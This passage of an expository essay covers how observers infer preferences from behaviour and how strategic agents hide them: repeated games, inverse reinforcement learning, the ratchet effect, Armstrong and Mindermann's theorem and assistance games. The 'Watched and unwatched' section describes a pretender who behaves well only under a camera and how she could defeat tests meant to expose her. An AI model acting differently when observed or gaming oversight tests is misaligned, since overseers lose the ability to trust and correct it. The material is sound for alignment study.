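Finally, both players know the initial odds, so Xenia always knows what Yusuf believes. A real deceiver may have to guess how suspicious her observer is. Castellon Koltun and colleagues cite a proof by Sylvain Sorin and Shmuel Zamir that if the informed player doesn't know the other's belief, the game's value may not converge as the game gets longer.

### Inferring an opponent's goal as the situation changes

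Xenia and Yusuf face the same choices in every round, but a burglar who gets through a door or a hacker who gets into a server faces new choices afterwards. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to such cases. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed person acts in her own interest without trying to influence what the observer infers. In the non-cooperative version, an attacker knows her own reward function, and a defender tries both to infer it and to stop her. Her gain is his loss, and both see the current situation and each other's moves.

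If the defender knows the attacker's strategy, he can update his belief b about her goal θ by Bayes' rule. Let π(a | s, θ) be the probability that an attacker with goal θ makes move a in situation s. After seeing the move, his new belief is

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′) b(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she wants payment records or wants to shut down a factory. A thief of records would attack the file server with probability 0.8, and a saboteur would do so with probability 0.4, as a diversion. If she attacks it, his belief that she wants the records rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds. If he had wrongly assumed that saboteurs never use diversions, he would have become certain.

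The attacker takes the defender's belief about her goal into account when she plans. For each situation and belief, she works out how an attacker with each possible goal should move, including goals she does not have, because what the defender infers from her move depends on what those other attackers would have done. She weighs the reward from the move against the value of continuing from the new situation, given what the defender now believes.

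The defender cannot do the same calculation, because he does not know her strategy. Zhang and colleagues have him solve a related problem, called the dual game, in which the attacker chooses her own goal and receives a bonus or penalty that depends on her choice. He keeps a number for each possible goal and updates these numbers as he sees her moves. They serve much the same purpose as a belief about her goal, but he can calculate them without knowing her strategy, and he can use them to find an equilibrium strategy for the original game.

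Zhang and colleagues tested an approximate version of this method in simulated attacks on computer networks. They generated 20 networks of each size from 6 to 10 nodes. The attacker had one of ten possible goals, and each attempt to advance succeeded with probability 0.8 unless the defender had blocked that route. Attackers earned less on average against a defender using this method than against one who had inferred a goal from records of earlier attacks and treated it as certain.

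The comparison favours the new method, because the attacker's goal had usually changed since the earlier attacks and the second defender could not revise his view of it. It shows that continuing to learn is better than relying on an outdated inference, but not how accurately the new defender identified the goal. Zhang and colleagues think he did better because the attacker eventually has to stop deceiving him and pursue what she wants.

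A smaller example in their paper shows how easily a defender can go wrong. A thief robs a museum or a gallery on each of two nights, and a guard watches one of them. Robbing the museum is worth 2/3 to her and robbing the gallery 1/3, but she gets only half as much if the guard is there. If he wrongly concludes from old records that she prefers the gallery, he guards it both nights while she robs the museum, and she gets 4/3. In the version meant to show the benefit of learning, he tosses a coin to decide where to stand on the first night, sees that she robs the museum, and guards the museum on the second. She then gets 1/2 on average the first night and 1/3 the second, or 5/6 in total.

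However, she could do better against this guard by visiting the gallery first. That is worth only 1/4 to her, but he would conclude that she preferred it. He would then guard it the next night, leaving her the museum, which is worth 2/3. Her total would be 11/12, so the learning guard's strategy is not his best one.

Suppose he initially thinks that she is equally likely to have this preference or the reverse. He should toss a coin on the first night, then return to the place she visited with probability 7/8. She then gets 7/8 in total whether she starts with the museum or the gallery. In equilibrium she also tosses a coin on the first night, so he learns nothing about her preference from her first visit. He still returns there most of the time, because otherwise she would gain by going straight to the museum. Someone who saw only the guard's behaviour might wrongly conclude that he had learned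 her preference.

### The ratchet effect

Traders share some interests, but those who expect to deal again have reasons to hide their preferences. A regulator who raises a firm's targets after a good year gives it a reason not to do too well. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It also arises when a seller bases a customer's next price on her past purchases.

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) describes a fishmonger who offers the same customer a fresh fish every day. A fish is always worth the same amount to her, but he does not know how much. Suppose her value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, his costs are zero, and he will see her twice. The table uses results from *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) for customers who plan ahead and for naive ones, who buy whenever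 the price is below their value.

| | First price | Next price if she buys | Next price if she refuses | Average total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive customer | 57 | 57 | 29 | 57 |
| Customer who plans ahead | 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Seller bound to a fixed price | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A customer who plans ahead buys the first fish for 30 only if a fish is worth at least 60 to her. If it is worth 50, buying on the first day would raise the second day's price to 60, so she would buy only one fish, at 30. If she refuses, she can buy one fish at 30 on the second day and is just as well off. In equilibrium she refuses, so the fishmonger can infer only that her value is below 60, whereas a naive customer's refusal would have shown that it was below 30.

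The fishmonger would earn more if he could commit to ignoring what he learns. At a fixed price of 50, his customer has no reason to hide anything, and he earns 50 instead of 45. The difference grows with the number of sales. Over 100 days, the fixed price brings in 2,500 on average. If he cannot commit, he charges almost nothing until the last few days, and his total revenue stays about the same however many days there are. Devanur and colleagues show that with a more limited promise, never to raise the price once she has bought, he earns roughly 700 over the 100 days. Telephone companies make this kind of promise in annual contracts.

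Naive customers can make the seller's problem worse. When most customers plan ahead, a refusal at a low price is suspicious. If some customers are naive, the refusal might be genuine, which makes the others' strategic refusals harder to detect. Patel and colleagues find that in the two-day case, once more than about 63 per cent of customers plan ahead, replacing some of them with naive ones reduces the seller's revenue, even though he earns more from each naive customer than from each of the others.

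If the sales go on indefinitely, naive customers can help him instead. When every customer plans ahead and is patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which he learns nothing and gives the fish away, but this equilibrium disappears once some customers are naive. Patel and colleagues describe other equilibria in which he learns from purchases and earns a substantial share of what he could get by committing himself, even if very few customers are naive. So how much an observer can learn from one person's choices depends partly on how other people behave.

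### Buyers who plan around a seller's inferences

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller to see whether agents that aim only to maximise their own reward would start to hide their preferences. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees which fruit she chose and how far away each one was, then sets prices for another apple and another orange. The buyer then purchases one of them. The two fruits' values to her add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

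The simplest buyer takes whichever fruit is worth more to her, given the effort of walking to it, without thinking about the seller. The simplest seller assumes he faces such a buyer and uses inverse reinforcement learning to work out what she likes. A more sophisticated buyer predicts what this seller will infer. A sceptical seller knows that she does this, and the most sophisticated buyer takes his scepticism into account when she chooses.

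Suppose an orange is worth 9.5 to the buyer and an apple 0.5, and the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9. This example ignores the small randomness that Alon and colleagues build into the buyer's choices. If she walks to the orange, she gains 0.5. The seller concludes that an orange must be worth at least 9 to her and charges 9, so she gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. If she eats the apple instead, she loses 0.5, but the seller learns only that an apple is probably worth more than 1 to her. His best price for an orange is then 4.75, so she gains 4.75 on the second fruit and 4.25 in total.

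With the apple this close, a sophisticated buyer takes it regardless of which fruit she prefers. The sceptical seller therefore ignores her choice and charges 5 for each fruit. He would take her choice much more seriously if she walked a long way for something. He is applying Spence's condition, because a short walk takes so little effort that it doesn't distinguish a pretender from anyone else.

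Alon and colleagues measured concealment using mutual information, the average amount that one thing reveals about another. In the simplified example, the naive buyer's choice carries about 0.47 bits about her preferences, and the sophisticated buyer's carries none. In the full simulation, the sophisticated buyer's choices revealed much less than the naive buyer's, especially when one fruit was close. Earlier researchers had produced concealment by explicitly rewarding agents for it. The sophisticated buyers had no such reward, and hid their preferences because they could predict how the seller would use them.

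Further sophistication made little difference. The sceptical seller had already discounted the choices that were easiest to fake, so the most sophisticated buyer could mislead him only in a few situations, mainly when the fruits were about equally far away.

The agents calculated these strategies from a complete model of their opponent, which real people rarely have. Alon and colleagues did not test whether people behave this way. Each agent also assumed that its opponent was exactly one level less sophisticated than itself, so a sceptical seller who meets a naive buyer will look for tricks in an honest choice. In a related study of a repeated game, Alon and other researchers found that such misplaced suspicion led agents to stop trusting each other and earn less.

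## What honest behaviour leaves undetermined, and what pretence adds

The fruit buyer hid her tastes from a seller who was trying to learn them. But an observer can also misread honest behaviour, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of preferences, beliefs and mistakes.

### Many rewards for one policy

Computer scientists usually frame the problem as inverse reinforcement learning. An observer knows which states the world can be in, which actions an agent can take in each state, and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. He also knows the agent's policy, the rule that determines what she does in every state. He wants to find her reward function, R(s, a), which gives the immediate value to her of taking action a in state s. In the original version, from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), he assumes that her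 policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would give her a higher expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

Even an observer who knows her policy perfectly can't tell which reward function she has. If every action in every state had the same reward, all policies would be equally good, so a constant reward function fits whatever she does.

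Other reward functions fit just as well and are harder to dismiss. Suppose a man walks from his house through a park to a café every morning, and ignore discounting. He may get 10 for reaching the café and nothing for entering the park. Or he may get 6 for entering the park, lose 6 if he turns back, and get 4 for going on to the café. Either way, the whole walk is worth 10 and turning back leaves him with 0, so he goes to the café. Researchers call this change potential shaping. Each step gains a bonus for the place he reaches and loses the bonus for the place he leaves. An observer could tell the two functions apart only if the man's walk could end in the park, because ending there would be worth 6 under one function and nothing under the other.

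Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the task as finding some reward function that would produce the same or sufficiently similar behaviour. That is enough for an engineer who wants a machine to imitate an expert. But as Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people also use these methods to find out what somebody really wants, and then the main problem is choosing among reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well.

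### Beliefs and values in the same bet

Economists found a related ambiguity in the theory of subjective probability. An observer watches a person bet on events and tries to infer both how likely she thinks each event is and how much she values the prizes. If she maximises expected utility, she weighs each prize by multiplying her probability for the event by the prize's utility if that event occurs, so halving the probability and doubling the utility leaves every bet the same. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens, but the observer can't confirm that from her bets.

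*Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) describes a concert promoter who hires an advertising agent. The agent thinks high, moderate and low demand are equally likely. He also envies the promoter, so his pay w is worth more to him when she earns less.

| Demand | His belief | Value of pay to him | Belief the promoter infers |
|---|---|---|---|
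| High | 1/3 | √w | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 1/3 | 1.5√w | 0.3 |
| Low | 1/3 | 2.5√w | 0.5 |

The promoter has watched him bet on demand and inferred his beliefs by assuming that money is always worth √w to him. These inferred beliefs predict all his bets correctly, but they mislead her when she writes his contract. She wants him to run a wide campaign, which rules out low demand but takes effort that lowers his utility by 3, instead of a narrow one, which takes effort that lowers it by 1. She offers him 16 if demand is moderate or high and nothing if it is low. She calculates that both campaigns are then worth 1 to him (√16 − 3 for the wide one and 0.5 × √16 − 1 for the narrow one), so 16 is just enough. In fact the wide campaign is worth ½(4 + 6) − 3 = 2 to him and the narrow one ⅓(4 + 6) − 1 = 2⅓, so he runs the narrow one. She keeps about 99 on average instead of the 134 she expected.

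In a second version, envy adds a fixed amount to his utility when demand is moderate or low, but does not change how much he values extra money. The promoter then infers his beliefs correctly but still offers a contract that leads him to run the wrong campaign.

The agent's choice of campaign is also behaviour, and it reveals information about his beliefs and values that his bets do not. Bets only divide money between events, whereas a campaign changes which events can happen. Karni has developed a theory that uses choices that affect events to separate beliefs from values. An observer can therefore resolve the ambiguity, but not by recording only bets, however many he sees.

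### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The café and concert examples assume that people choose what is best by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for how rational she is and for all her biases and errors. The observer already knows her policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and must find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

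Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy. An observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour without assuming something about the planner.

Suppose a man takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. The table gives four explanations for his behaviour and what a machine would do to help him if it accepted each one.

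| How he chooses | What he wants | How to help him |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the best action | To stay dry, and to carry nothing he doesn't need | Offer him a lift when it rains |
| He takes the worst action | To get wet, and to carry things he doesn't need | Soak him |
| He follows a fixed rule, whatever he wants | Nothing | Do anything, since all outcomes are equal |
| He takes the best action | To do exactly what he already does | Keep him doing it |

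A helper that cannot choose among such explanations has no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and others about regret, which is how far the helper falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. The helper cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the man's behaviour.

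This ambiguity is worse than the others. Two reward functions that differ only in scale represent the same preferences. If an agent always acts optimally, an observer can learn more by watching the agent in new environments, as with the man whose walk might end in the park. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the umbrella man would do in every environment, and the four explanations still fit equally well.

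### Why simple descriptions do not settle it

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

A programmer can get the man's policy by taking the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits his behaviour and applying the planner to the reward function. She can then write a new planner that ignores its input and follows this policy, and combine it with a reward of zero. The extra instructions are short, so the explanation that he wants nothing is at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. The same is true of the explanation that he wants only to do what he already does. Any pair also has a reversed version, with the opposite reward function and a planner that makes the opposite choices, which takes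 little more than two extra minus signs to write.

A reversed description can even be shorter than the correct one. "Maximise minus wetness" and "minimise wetness" lead to the same behaviour, but the second is shorter. If someone chose it for that reason and took "wetness" to be the reward function, they would conclude that the man wants to get wet and always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to have a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains these choices but doesn't mark them as errors. People disagree about which choices are errors, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

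This part is a conjecture, and weaker than the rest. If the man's brain really works by wanting things and planning how to get them, a reasonable explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. Even a small difference could matter a lot, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But when two descriptions are nearly equal in length, which one is shorter can depend on the programming language, and the true one is not guaranteed to be shorter.

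Physicists can find better laws than "Everything happens as it does", even though that law is short for anyone who already has a complete history of the universe. They can set up new conditions and see whether a law predicts the result. An observer who already knows what the man would do in every situation has no such test left, so the success of physics is not a counterexample to the argument.

### Can we simply assume that people are roughly rational?

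One could reply that we needn't treat the four explanations of the umbrella equally, because we have good reason to think that people mostly choose what they want. Evolution can't be that reason, because natural selection favours certain behaviour, and the reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour. Animals that didn't eat or flee from predators died out, but an animal that wanted to starve, and always did the opposite of what it wanted, would have survived just as well as one that wanted to eat.

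A better reason to reject the reversed explanation comes from what we mean by wanting. Functionalists define a desire by its part in motivating action, so for them a state of mind that always leads a man to avoid rain cannot be a desire to get wet. This is a good argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann can accept it, because they claim that such assumptions do not follow from observation. They call them normative assumptions, and think that people must share many of them, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes.

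Assuming that people are roughly rational helps less with everyday mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If we assume that people generally do what they want, we will conclude that she wants to smoke. We could ask her, but her answer is also behaviour, and we would have to decide whether to trust what she says or what she does. Or we could study how she plans when we know what she wants, for example in a game with a cash prize, and assume that she plans the same way elsewhere. This assumption is narrower and easier to defend, but it may be false for smoking, because the game doesn't involve an addiction.

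### The poker hand

Even an observer who is sure that someone is rational can fail to learn what she wants if he doesn't know what she believes. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice and Bob are playing the last round of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is very unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. She can call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold and let him take the pot. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win.

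Suppose the pot contains 100 and calling costs Alice 50, while folding neither gains nor loses her anything. If she judges by the cards, she thinks she has a 99 per cent chance of winning, so calling gains her 98.5 on average. If she judges by Bob's confidence, she thinks she has a 20 per cent chance, so calling loses her 40 − 20 = 20 on average.

| | Judges by the cards | Judges by Bob's confidence |
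|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

If she calls, either she wants to win money and expects to win, or she wants to lose money and expects to lose. A fold fits the other two combinations of desire and expectation. The observer therefore learns something about how her beliefs and desires are combined, but nothing about either alone.

He could learn more if Alice had seen Bob's cards, because her beliefs would no longer be in doubt. He could also examine how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Her motives seem obvious from the programs only if the reader trusts that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that,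 and nothing in a human brain has such a label. Asking her is not much more reliable, because if she is losing on purpose to please Bob, she has good reason to deny it.

### Watched and unwatched

Suppose a shop assistant sometimes finds lost wallets, each containing 50. Some are on the shop floor, where a camera records her, and some are in a yard without a camera. If the camera shows her keeping a wallet, she loses her job, which costs her 1,000. An honest assistant has reward function B, which assigns 100 to returning a wallet and 50 to keeping it. A pretender has reward function A, which assigns 0 to returning it and 50 to keeping it.

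| | Watched: return | Watched: keep | Unwatched: return | Unwatched: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (B) | 100 | −950 | 100 | 50 |
| Pretender (A) | 0 | −950 | 0 | 50 |

Both assistants return every wallet they find on the shop floor, but only the pretender keeps the ones he finds in the yard. If the manager has only the camera's recordings, the two assistants give him identical data. Each was certain to return the wallet, so by Bayes' rule a return doesn't change the odds that an assistant is a pretender. If the manager starts out thinking one assistant in ten is a pretender, he should still think so after a thousand returned wallets. Knowing that both assistants are perfectly rational, and knowing exactly what they believe, won't help him. The courtier who hunted all his life is the extreme case, because he believed somebody was always watching.

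Pretence creates a different problem from irrationality. The umbrella man's behaviour was ambiguous even to someone who knew all of it. The pretender's behaviour in the yard would distinguish her from the honest assistant, but the manager's sample contains only situations in which she has a reason to pretend, so more observations of the same kind wouldn't help him.

If he does find out what happens in the yard, he also faces the older problem. An assistant who keeps wallets there may want the money, or she may want to return them but give in to temptation when she is alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe manipulation with a similar pair of situations. In one, a machine leaves a person alone, and in the other it takes control of his behaviour, say with drugs or brain surgery. His later behaviour fits both a rational person who now wants something else and a person who still has his old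 preferences but can't act on them because of the machine.

Several kinds of evidence could separate the honest assistant from the pretender:

- **Behaviour in the yard.** This works only if she really believes that nobody is watching.
- **Different chances of detection.** If the camera works with probability q, keeping a wallet is worth 50 − 1,000q to the pretender, so she keeps it whenever q is below 5 per cent. The honest assistant returns it at any q.
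- **Larger sums.** The pretender would keep a wallet containing 1,500 even on camera, though so much money might tempt an honest assistant too.
- **Interest in the camera.** If the camera is equally likely to be on or off, it is worth up to 25 to the pretender to find out which before she decides. The honest assistant has no use for the information.
- **How she decides.** A record of her reasoning might show that she considers the camera, if the manager can interpret it correctly.

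A pretender who expected such tests could show no interest in the camera and hand in the wallet with 1,500 in it, much as the informed player in a repeated game gives up some gains to protect her secret.

### Learning from honest people who make mistakes

Observers can still learn a lot if their assumptions about a person are correct, and sometimes if they are only partly correct. Skalse and Abate studied how wrong an observer's model of behaviour can be before it misleads him. In their framework, he has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce this data if his model were true. His model is robust to an error if the reward function he finds is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean that both make the same policies optimal or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

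A model on which people always act optimally is not robust to any error. The most common alternative is the Boltzmann model, on which people choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The person then chooses them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. An observer who wrongly thinks β is 2 will infer values of 1, 0.5 and 0 (up to an added constant), which represent the same preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error that always leaves the whole ranking intact.

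The Boltzmann model tolerates many more errors if the observer only needs to know which policies are optimal. He can identify them as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. If she chose the three actions 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the time, he would be right about the best action but wrong about the order of the other two.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or to a wrong view of what each action leads to. Suppose a student takes a bicycle now instead of a laptop in a year. The bicycle is worth 10 to her and the laptop 15, but she counts next year's rewards at half their value. An observer who assumes she counts them at 90 per cent will infer that the laptop is worth at most 11.1 to her, and may conclude that she likes the bicycle more. Skalse and Abate found this result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount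 factor somewhat arbitrarily. The theorem requires exact equivalence, though, and they expect a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a similar reward function.

Other researchers have tried to reduce such errors by building known human weaknesses into the model. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After Alice has put it off for six days, an observer who assumes she is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident that she doesn't care about it. When she finishes it on the last day, this observer has to attribute her whole record to noise. An observer who allows that she might procrastinate never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

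Evans and colleagues built a program that jointly infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. It allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. If a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such a person may plan to eat at a vegetarian café but give in when she passes a doughnut shop. If she foresees this, she may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

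In one test, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The human judges are a questionable standard, since they may share the program's assumptions about temptation without being right. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs alternatives to human judgements.

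Accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct reward function either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. He may even predict better than an observer who understands her goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it.

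### Demonstrators who are still learning, or never do very well

A person may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone learn, such as a viewer trying out different kinds of film. They first assume only that the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning that his average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by guessing that the viewer's most recent choice is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most the viewer's total loss plus 1.

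The observer can't count on learning anything else. A viewer who always watches thrillers may like only thrillers, or may like all films equally, as with the constant reward function. Any estimate of how much he likes comedies will be badly wrong in at least one of these cases.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result if the viewer follows the Boltzmann model and his estimates of his own rewards become accurate over time. The observer can then learn from his mistakes how he ranks the other options. If β is 1 and he ends up watching thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.7, more to him than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than documentaries. This requires the observer to know β and the viewer to keep watching some of every genre.

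Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. They don't need a model of how people make mistakes. The observer keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits, so each new demonstrator can only narrow the set.

For example, suppose two cooks serve a diner who likes exactly one of three dishes. That dish is worth 1 to him and the others are worth 0. One cook serves fish and lamb equally often, and the other serves fish and pasta equally often. The observer knows that each cook falls short of the best menu by at most 1/2 on average. If the diner liked lamb, the cook who never serves it would fall short by 1, and the same goes for pasta. So he likes fish, although neither cook is close to the best menu.

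But if the diner might like more than one dish, he might like all three equally, and then neither cook falls short. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a constant reward function always remains possible, so the observer needs a further reason to reject it. Their guarantees also require the stated limits to be correct and the demonstrators to cover enough of the possible behaviour.

### If the demonstrator is strategic

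Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds if a person behaves strategically, because it covers every possible policy. The positive results depend on assumptions that a pretender can violate on purpose.

A no-regret learner can mislead an observer for a while. If a viewer fakes a taste for documentaries for his first hundred films out of ten thousand, his average loss still becomes small, and the observer's guesses eventually become correct. If he keeps up the pretence for as long as anyone watches, his average loss does not shrink, so he is no longer a no-regret learner, and the observer guesses wrong every time. A viewer who imitates the Boltzmann model can mislead the observer more, because he can make the observer infer any ranking he likes by choosing how often to watch each kind of film.

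Kim and colleagues' method fails if a demonstrator lies about her limit. Suppose the diner likes lamb. The cook who serves only fish and pasta then falls short by 1. If she persuades the observer that she falls short by at most a half, he will again conclude that the diner likes fish.

The Boltzmann model could expose a pretending shop assistant if she were as careless as an honest one. Keeping a watched wallet instead of returning it loses the pretender 950 and the honest assistant 1,050. If both made random mistakes with a β of 0.005, the pretender would keep about 0.9 per cent of watched wallets and the honest assistant about 0.5 per cent, so a long enough record would distinguish them. But the pretender has good reason to take more care. Adding "pretender" to the list of types in a program like Evans and colleagues' would not help either. If she never slips, the program will assign that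 type the same probability after watching her as before.

The assumption of honesty matters just as much when an observer asks questions. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) defines a successful learning procedure as one that accurately identifies a person's preferences from truthful answers. Incentive compatibility, meaning the person has no reason to answer untruthfully, is a separate condition. The paper also defines how many questions a procedure needs to meet both conditions.

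## Learning values from people who know they are being learned from

A customer may hide her preferences from a seller who could use them to charge her more. If an assistant could use them to help her, she has a reason to make them easy to infer, so she may behave differently from how she would alone even though she has nothing to hide.

### Teaching an assistant

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced a model of this situation that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions and a parameter θ that describes what the person values. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her.

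Sharing a person's reward is different from copying her reward function. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning could work out by inverse reinforcement learning that coffee is rewarding. If it adopted that function as its own, it would get coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game it gets coffee for the person because it is rewarded when she has it.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, she also benefits from teaching it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person who needs office supplies makes two items. The robot sees which ones she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

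| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If she were alone, she would make two staples. If she did that with the robot watching, it would infer only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples. By making one of each she gives up 0.02 and gets a much better response. Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

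She hasn't lied, but a robot that mistook her lesson for ordinary behaviour would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. The mistake does no harm here, since 50 of each is the right response anyway. But if the robot later had to choose between 60 staples and 60 paperclips, it could choose wrongly, because it would be certain that she didn't mind which. A robot that expected her to teach would still be unsure which she preferred, and could ask.

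Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. One program moved around a grid while a second inferred a reward function from its path, then took over from a random square. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so its path gave the learner little information about other areas. An "instructive" demonstrator also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, learners did significantly better after instructive demonstrations. They did best when their model of the demonstrator included a moderate number of mistakes. A learner that models the demonstrator's moves as random gets no information from a path, while one that models them as perfect can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

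The simulations involved no people, so they show how someone ought to teach, not how people actually teach. The best pair of strategies also requires the human and the robot to interpret a demonstration in the same way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program the human. If the robot mistakes a deliberate lesson for an error, the human would have done better to behave normally.

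### When to be honest with your own assistant

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, state that a user has no reason to lie to an assistant that maximises her payoff. In their game, a person reports some of her choices to an assistant, which then acts, does nothing or lets her decide. A false report could only lead the assistant towards something she likes less. The one exception they mention is when a passing error of judgement makes the worse of two options look better to her, when her best move at that moment may be to mislead the assistant. They expect honesty to be better in repeated dealings, but leave the proof for later work.

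Real assistants may not serve their users so faithfully. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, calculates how much a person can gain by lying to any assistant that turns her report into an action. An action is reachable if some report would lead the assistant to take it. Because she chooses among reachable actions when she chooses a report, the most she can gain by lying is the value to her of the best reachable action minus the value of the action that follows an honest report. This difference is the assistant's within-range regret.

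For example, suppose a painting is worth 100 to a buyer, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, and in a second-price auction she pays the highest rival bid. The table compares an assistant that bids the value she reports with one that bids half that value.

| Auction | Assistant bids | Average gain if she reports 100 | Best report | Average gain from best report | Within-range regret |
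|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | The reported value | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Second-price | The reported value | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| First-price | Half the reported value | 25 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Second-price | Half the reported value | 37.5 | 200 | 50 | 12.5 |

Someone whose assistant bids half the value she reports should exaggerate that value in a second-price auction, even though such auctions are famous for rewarding honesty. Whether honesty is her best choice depends on whether the assistant's way of bidding suits the auction. Dube points out that Kolumbus and Nisan's learning programs also make honesty optimal in the first-price auction but not in the second-price one.

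The identity follows almost directly from the definitions, and Dube claims only that it generalises earlier results about auctions. Low within-range regret doesn't mean that an assistant is good. An assistant that always bids 10 has no within-range regret, because nothing the buyer says can change its bid. The identity also assumes that the other bidders' assistants stay fixed, so it doesn't cover cases like that of the two firms, where the rival's program adapted to a false cost. A constrained assistant can also reward dishonesty. If a limit prevents an honest request from producing the user's best option, but some other request would still produce it, she gains by misdescribing what she wants.

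### Steering a recommender

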